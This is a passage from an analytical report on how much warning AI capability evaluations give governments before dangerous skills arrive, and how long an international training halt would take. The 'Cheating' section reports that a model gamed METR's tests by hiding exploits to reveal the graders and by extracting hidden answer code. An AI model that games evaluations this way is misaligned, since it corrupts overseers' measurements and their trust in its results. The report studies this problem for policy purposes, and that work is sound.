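if they erase none. With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after a failed command, so network attacks are closer to the second case. Forty failures are then weak reassurance about an agent that can keep trying.

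Even these limits hold only if the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared states, no other route to the goal exists, and no hidden cause makes all the attempts succeed together. The tests cannot check any of these conditions.

### Predicting scores from general ability

Forecasting full success also requires predicting what future models will be able to do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that models' scores on simple benchmarks predicted how well the models performed as agents on two collections of tasks. Programming scores were especially informative.

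In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to models that did not exist yet. They fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which are based on people choosing the better of two chatbots' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to scores on a given test.

To check the method, they hid the newer results among 38 models and predicted them from the older ones, on six benchmarks. For the best models at each point, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast straight from the release date. They then made these forecasts:

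| Test | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best tools | Date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates assume the best tools, except for RE-Bench, where only results with simple tools were available.

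The forecasts have been fairly accurate where later results allow a rough comparison. In METR's study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 66% of a sample of SWE-bench problems in September 2025, which is between the two forecasts for January 2026. The scores above 80% on Cybench in *CT0* are consistent with a forecast of 90% for December 2026, though they cover only a subset of the challenges, with three attempts allowed. The best agent had already scored about 0.6 on RE-Bench by April 2025.

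The forecast intervals are much too wide to time a halt. The one for RE-Bench covers almost eight years. With simple tools, Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, nearly two years later than with the best tools. That gap is longer than five of the seven finished lead times in the table. Their checks also covered periods as short as two months and mostly used question-and-answer benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how well the method forecasts agents a year or more ahead.

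A forecast can predict a test score exactly and still miss whether the system's work is usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a small set of real software problems, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

### Estimating difficulty from models' results

If forecasters knew how hard the dangerous task was, they could place it on the same scale as existing tests and see how far the best model had to go. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. It assumes that

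log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b),

where p is the chance of success, θ the ability of the model, b the difficulty of the task, and a how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Given enough passes and failures, a computer can estimate all three without anyone saying how hard a task is.

On METR's tasks, estimated difficulty closely followed the logarithm of the time people needed (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each additional unit of difficulty meant about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used that relationship to predict human times for other tests. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two, although the overall fit was weaker (R² = 0.45). A twofold error equals one doubling of the time horizon, or nearly four months at the latest rate. Liu and colleagues also found a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's original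 figure.

But Liu and colleagues had to leave out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved. When every model fails a task, the results show only that the task is too hard for all of them, not how close any model came. No model completes a dangerous task end to end until the lead time is over, so BRIDGE cannot measure that task's difficulty early enough to give warning.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) partly gets around this by predicting difficulty from the task itself. Its method combines information about a coding task with information about the model and its tools, and it made useful predictions for tasks whose results had been held out. Those tasks came from existing coding benchmarks, so using the method for an attack harder than any task in them would mean extrapolating, with no results to check the prediction against.

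Harmless stand-ins raise a similar problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers first show that a stand-in predicts results on other, similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That would be better than assuming the stand-in works, but an R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Warnings from inside a training run

The most exact forecasts so far come from looking inside very small models as they learn. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer language models that differed only in their random starting point, to predict when each would acquire *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, if "A B" has already appeared, a model with this skill predicts B after the next A.

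Induction depends on a simpler part of the network that looks back at the previous word. Howe set an alarm to go off when that part had formed. Induction followed a median of 975 training steps later, about 15% of the run. The models that triggered the alarm first were almost always the first to learn induction. An alarm based on the model's overall training error predicted that order equally well, but it went off only 50 steps before induction, when the change was already under way.

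Howe then tested the rule, fixed in advance, on new models. The predicted interval, 300 steps wide, contained the moment the skill appeared in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule failed when the learning rate or the amount of data per step changed, because the wait between the alarm and the skill more than doubled in some runs. But the alarm came at a nearly constant proportion of the way to the skill, about 84% across 80 runs, and a forecast based on that proportion was right in all five runs of a further test.

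False alarms were a more serious problem. In one artificial language, the simpler mechanism was useful on its own. Howe trained ten models on this language that could not acquire induction, and the alarm went off for all ten. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behavior removed the false alarms. A component skill can evidently appear because it is useful, whether or not the full skill will follow, so any halt triggered by component tests also risks false alarms.

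Howe says that the results do not establish that the method would work on frontier models. Induction is a single, well-understood skill with a known precursor, but nobody knows of a comparable precursor for most dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers also train one very expensive model at a time, so they cannot learn the proportion from a set of similar runs or count false alarms on models in which the skill was deliberately blocked.

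Even if the proportion carried over, the warning would be short. If a training run lasted 100 days and the skill appeared on the last day, the warning would come about 16 days before the end, and only the developer would see it.

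## How much of the warning is lost before governments see it

A developer can learn of a model's new skill the day its own tests reveal it. Governments usually find out only after the company has let outsiders test the model and they have published their results. A test that underrates a model adds to the delay, because no warning comes until a stronger model is tested. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how long each of these delays lasts.

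### Testing and publication

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Its staff connect the model to suitable tools, try it on a small practice set, and then start about 1,000 runs. The runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart them because the equipment fails or a task turns out to be faulty. Several people review suspected cheating before METR calculates the result.

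Publishing can take longer than testing. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published its estimate on May 8, at least five weeks later. Part of the delay came from METR's policy of publishing time horizons only once a model is public, because Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until April 7. METR published its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day the model was released in November 2025, but its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 came 15 days after release and its figure for Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after. METR's May update still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which had already finished The Last Ones.

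Broader assessments are slower. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The public report appeared on May 19, nine weeks after the testing ended. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report covered models from mid-July and was published almost four months later, on November 5. If the latest doubling time held, the best models' time horizon would have roughly doubled over those months.

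A government with its own testers may learn of results before they are published. AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra almost three months after the model's release, but British ministers could have heard about them earlier because AISI is part of their government. Other states, whose agreement an international halt also needs, would have had to wait for publication or trust Britain's account.

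### Models that only the company has

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company's own staff are using a model, long before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

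Companies rarely say when a model first became usable, so the gap between internal and public models is hard to measure, but recent cases suggest it is at least about a month. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and released the model 27 days later. METR had an early version of Mythos Preview between one and five weeks before Anthropic announced it. Both figures are minimums, because each company had its model before these periods began.

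If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model one month ahead of the best public model has a horizon 21% longer, and a model three months ahead has one 78% longer. If the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours, a company's model three months ahead would have a horizon of 21 hours, slightly more than the 20 hours a human expert takes to complete The Last Ones.

### Token budgets and later checkpoints

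Testing a model promptly doesn't help if the test underestimates what the model can do. Working with Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of cyber tasks. A tool condensed each model's earlier work so the model could keep working past the limit on how much text it can hold at once. Models released around November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets, while older models gained less. Models could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

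In the middle of METR's curve, an increase of eight percentage points equals about half a doubling of the time horizon, or two months of progress at the latest rate. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens might therefore report a skill about two months late. The delay is much longer at 2.5 million tokens, the cap on AISI's narrow suite. AISI found a horizon six times as long at 50 million tokens, a difference of about nine months at the same rate.

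In AISI's data, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a treaty set its trigger at a 20% success rate, this model would reach it only if testers allowed enough tokens.

An attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000, so cost is a poor reason for a government to test with a small token budget. The cost is not much of an obstacle for an attacker either. AISI's result covers only cyber tasks, though, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest larger token budgets may not help as much on all software tasks.

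Companies also keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but it was not a new release. Under a treaty that required one test per release, testers would have recorded only the lower success rate.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can measure a model only if some of its tasks are still too hard for that model. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 but called the new version "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR, 2026). In April, Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the latest rate of progress, models would take 13 months to get from the low end of that interval to the high end. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

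By May, METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable. A halt set to trigger at a 40-hour horizon could not have relied on the suite, however capable the models became. METR added longer tasks six months later, in November. Such tasks take a long time to prepare because people have to do them first. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

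Other tests have become too easy for models sooner than their designers expected. *Think Fast* measures how long a task a model can handle without first writing out its reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is so wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the suite.

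### Cheating

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. In some tasks, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
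|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

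Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure can hide ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task without cheating. In a test meant to warn of cyberattacks, the cheating may itself demonstrate the skill being tested, since breaking into a test environment is a small cyberattack. Governments would have to agree on the scoring rule before the test, because afterwards a state that opposed a halt could choose the figure that suited it.

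### What early access gives back

Companies can recover some of the lost time by letting outsiders test models earlier. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, before the model's release in July. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

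*Embedded assessors*, who work inside a company, can see models even earlier. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and can use internal tools. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ended on October 29 and appeared a week later, compared with nine weeks for the spring report.

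The public got that assessment quickly, but Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose this and did, adding that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that saw only the published version could not judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. That would matter a great deal if the government had to persuade a rival state to stop training.

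OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months following models through training, testing and internal use. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief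 executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious limit. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI has, but they may not publish any results about internal-only models. Their complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If they found that an unreleased model had crossed a dangerous threshold, OpenAI's directors would know, but the agreement gives governments no right to be told.

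Companies can also ask for time before findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. But a model's ability to take over a network can't be fixed in the same way, and delaying publication of that finding gives governments less warning.

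Some laws require developers to report to governments directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. These deadlines are short compared with the other delays, but they apply only to incidents, and a model that passes a dangerous test inside a laboratory has not caused one. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is closer to what a halt would need. However, these summaries are normally due every three months, which is longer than some lead times in network attack.

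### Subtracting from twelve months and from two

On The Last Ones, AI systems first finished the attack twelve months after they first completed an expert-level exercise and two months after they first completed half the steps. The table subtracts the delays from future lead times, which are assumed to be the same lengths. With early access, assessors inside the company test new models immediately, use large token budgets and publish without waiting. Without it, a month passes before outsiders get the model, publication takes as long as it did for METR's spring report, and testers stop at 10 million tokens.

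| | With early access | Without early access |
|---|---|---|
| Model available only inside the company | 0 months | 1 month |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Company review and publication | 0 | 2 |
| Underrated ability | 0 | 2 |
| Total delay | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Left of a 12-month lead | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Left of a 2-month lead | 1.5 | −3.5 |

The month each model spends inside the company before release shortens the government's warning. The government learns of the model that can do the parts a month late, but the danger begins as soon as the company has the model that can do the whole task. Because both models are held for a month, their release dates are as far apart as the dates on which the company first had them, and the warning is a month shorter than that gap.

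The total without early access is an estimate. It could be too high because some of the delays can overlap, for example if a company reviews early results while testing continues. It could also be too low, because a tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens could lose about nine months instead of two. Together with the other delays, that would use up even the twelve-month lead.

With a two-month lead and no early access, a company would have a model that could do the whole task three and a half months before governments learned that models could do the parts. Better measurement alone would not prevent this. Even if testers judged the model's ability perfectly and published in one month instead of two, governments would still find out two and a half months after the company had such a model.

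## How long states need to agree on a halt and make it hold

A government that receives a warning in time still has to get other governments to act on it. Halt time has five parts. First, governments have to agree that models have become dangerous enough to justify a halt. Second, they have to negotiate terms, such as which training must stop and who may check. Third, the agreement has to take effect, which for a treaty usually requires ratification in each country. Fourth, companies have to stop training. Fifth, each state needs evidence that the others have stopped. Halt time strictly ends when training stops, but the fifth part is included because a state that can't check on its rivals may refuse to stop, or may soon start again.

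These parts can overlap, since engineers can build monitoring equipment while diplomats negotiate terms. States have never halted AI training by agreement, so the best evidence on timing comes from treaties about other dangerous things.

### The nuclear test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put the American government under great political pressure to do the same. Before deciding, President Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to work out whether anyone could test in secret.

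The scientists met in Geneva on July 1 and finished their report on August 21. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On August 22, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did too. Talks on a permanent ban were to open on October 31, ten weeks later.

All three countries ran last-minute tests in September and October, and on November 7 Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had tested again after the talks opened. AI companies would have the same reason to hurry before a deadline. Even if none of them sped up, time horizons would grow by about 55% during ten weeks' notice, at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

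The moratorium on nuclear tests had no treaty or inspectors behind it, and it lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it was resuming tests, and exploded a bomb two days later. The United States followed within weeks. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Negotiations on a permanent ban kept stalling over inspection. American officials first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later 8 to 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider as few as 5. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and then none. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A country that trails in AI could refuse inspectors for the same reason.

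The deadlock ended when the negotiators stopped trying to ban all nuclear tests. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had drafted a treaty that allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad. When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev immediately ruled out inspections. The negotiators turned to the existing draft and initialed a treaty on July 25, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII* in the U.S. State Department's official history. The three governments signed it on August 5, the U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, and it took effect on October 10.

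Those ten days in Moscow followed almost five years of formal talks. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the total as more than eight years of negotiations.

### Ozone, missiles and chemical weapons

States protected the ozone layer in two steps. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits on any chemical. Talks on limits began in December 1986 and led to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and its first limit, a freeze on the use of certain chlorofluorocarbons, began that July. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that proposals for governing AI have neglected this two-step model. The model lets states start cooperating early, but it doesn't bind them to halt anything until the second step.

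The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best precedent for a halt with inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and talks resumed only in March 1985. In February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped tying a deal on these missiles to limits on space weapons, and the two countries signed the treaty that December. Once it took effect on June 1, 1988, neither side could produce or flight-test the missiles, and each had three years to destroy those it had. Inspectors could start checking the declared sites after 30 days and had to finish their first round within 90.

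The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer. A working group in Geneva began work on it in 1980, and negotiators finished the text in September 1992. It took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Talks started in 1982, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1991. It didn't take effect until December 1994, partly because the Soviet Union broke up. It had a term of 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

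| Agreement | Negotiating terms | Bringing it into force | Stopping the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | 7 weeks of expert talks | No ratification | 10 weeks |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 57 months | 2.5 months | At once, except underground |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 9 months | 15 months | 6 months to the first freeze |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | 6 months | Production at once, destruction within 3 years |
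| START, 1991 | 9 years | 40 months | Cuts over 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 12 years | 56 months | 26 years to destroy declared stockpiles |
| Security Council Resolution 1373, 2001 | 17 days | At once | Reports due within 90 days |

The table makes agreement look quicker than it usually is, because it includes only talks that succeeded. The full test ban that negotiators wanted in 1958 became a treaty in 1996 and has still not taken effect.

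### What made the fast ones fast

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on September 28, 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money. Such orders bind all UN members without ratification. Much of the text came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that had not yet taken effect, and the great powers already wanted to do most of what the resolution required.

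That last condition is the hardest to repeat. A halt would require the United States and China to give up something they both value, and either could veto a resolution. If the two had already made a deal, though, the Council could extend it to everyone else within weeks, as long as Russia, France and Britain did not veto it.

Shocks also help states agree faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites September 11 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as evidence that grave threats can lead to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. But after the missile crisis, the great powers still took nine months to agree on a test ban and almost twelve months in total to bring it into force, even though a draft had existed since August 1962.

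In 1963 the negotiators also left underground tests out of the ban because they could not check them from a distance. That got them a treaty, but underground testing became routine and the arms race went on. The equivalent for AI would be a halt that states could verify with satellites and spies alone. They can probably tell from heat and electricity use that a large data center is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They could check a complete shutdown of the largest data centers fairly easily, but a shutdown would also cut off the customers.

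### AI diplomacy in 2026

After 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, governments agreed in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

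Talks between the United States and China matter more for a halt, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. In November 2023 the two governments decided to hold formal talks on AI. Their representatives first met six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

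The think tank IFP recommends using the new dialogue to prepare ways to verify an agreement. That seems the most useful thing the dialogue could do for a future halt, since the two governments could begin without agreeing that a halt is needed.

Other efforts have been quicker but less demanding. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).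 That deadline falls in November 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the shortest deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six American companies have until December 31, three months after the September 29 signing, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A government can move that fast when it is dealing with six domestic companies and the commitments are voluntary, but none of these initiatives obliges anyone to stop training.

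### Finding the chips

A halt has to cover more than the two leading countries, the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, draft a halt agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

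Enforcement begins with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones. The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep chips outside monitored sites if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the upper limit.

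Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is more permissive. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and would let training continue under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries would trace existing chips through sales records, move them to sites that both could audit, and send inspectors to the factories that make new ones. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox write, in a summary of an interview about the plan, that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

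In a country with a million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. At the same speed, they would reach 10²⁴ calculations in under a day, so hiding them would defeat the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Plan A can tolerate this because the audited projects would stay far ahead. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

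Better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, two years from now 15,000 hidden chips could do what takes 135,000 today. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

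### Proving that training has stopped

A monitored data center can keep serving existing models during a halt, so inspectors must be able to tell that work from training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. These measures would show that the declared chips have not moved, but not what the chips are being used for.

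Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how chips are used. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. States could set up some of these with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

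Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They rated a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies "maybe" after the same five years. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread one training run across many small data centers, so a rougher system might be ready sooner.

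| Method | Time to prepare | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | None, once inspectors have access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Reliable checks on what data centers compute | Up to 5 years | Harack and colleagues |

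Engineers are trying to shorten these times by adding monitoring to chips already in use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets the goal of a system that states could install in weeks or months using existing parts. Nobody has yet built such a system at full scale. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips.

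Some of the equipment should be cheap. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to monitor traffic entering and leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center. Monitoring traffic inside the data center is harder and would probably have to start gradually. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion.

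States would also have to decide in advance what to do when the equipment reports a problem. According to the working draft, a failed check could mean cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. The agreement will collapse if states treat every failed check as a violation, but a state can cheat safely if the others accept every excuse.

Inspection rules can take years to agree on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, did not settle on its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. The INF Treaty's inspectors could begin 30 days after the treaty took effect because the negotiators had settled the procedures and listed the sites beforehand.

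### How long a halt would hold

A halt may become easier to break the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. This help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

But companies keep adding chips during the halt. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed work would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The other side would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring. Gan calculates that the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

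Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the results don't predict when a real halt would fail. But they suggest that the five-year pause in Plan A, which would begin in 2035, would need cheap monitoring or limits on new chips.

### The shortest possible halt time

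Adding the fastest example of each step gives a rough minimum for the whole process. In 1958, experts took seven weeks to agree on what they could detect. In 1963, the final talks took ten days, and signing and ratifying the treaty took another eleven weeks. Companies can stop a training run within days. These steps add up to about four and a half months. If inspectors worked as quickly as they did under the INF Treaty, they would finish their first round of inspections up to three months later.

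If leaders ordered a halt the day they agreed on it, without waiting for ratification, the total would fall to about two months. No real agreement has been fast at every stage. The 1958 moratorium took four months from the start of the expert talks, and the 1963 treaty took almost a year from the Cuban missile crisis. The Montreal Protocol took 31 months from the first talks on limits to its first freeze, and the INF Treaty took six and a half years from the first formal talks to the end of production.

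Even two months is realistic only if a draft is ready, as it was in 1963. Verification could take longer than the diplomacy. If China or the United States refused to stop until monitoring equipment was in place, and the equipment took one to two years to prepare, halt time would be at least that long. States could avoid this delay by building the equipment in advance, or by relying on inspectors and intelligence agencies until it is ready.

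### When one company pauses

A company that pauses on its own can skip almost all of this. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 needed no agreement from any other developer or government. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

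*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause may well be substantial for Anthropic, but it slows the field much less. In Lifland's reply to Amodei, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

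By that estimate, each week of Anthropic's delay gives the world about ten more hours. One likely reason is that other companies keep training. Anthropic also continues its smaller-scale research, so it can use what it learns when the large run begins. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be wrong by a lot, but even if the true figure were ten times as high, the world would gain less than a month.

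A pause by one company could still help start a wider one. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in March 1958, and the pressure this put on the United States helped bring about the moratorium. But the other powers took seven months to join, and by then the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

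## Whether the warning is long enough

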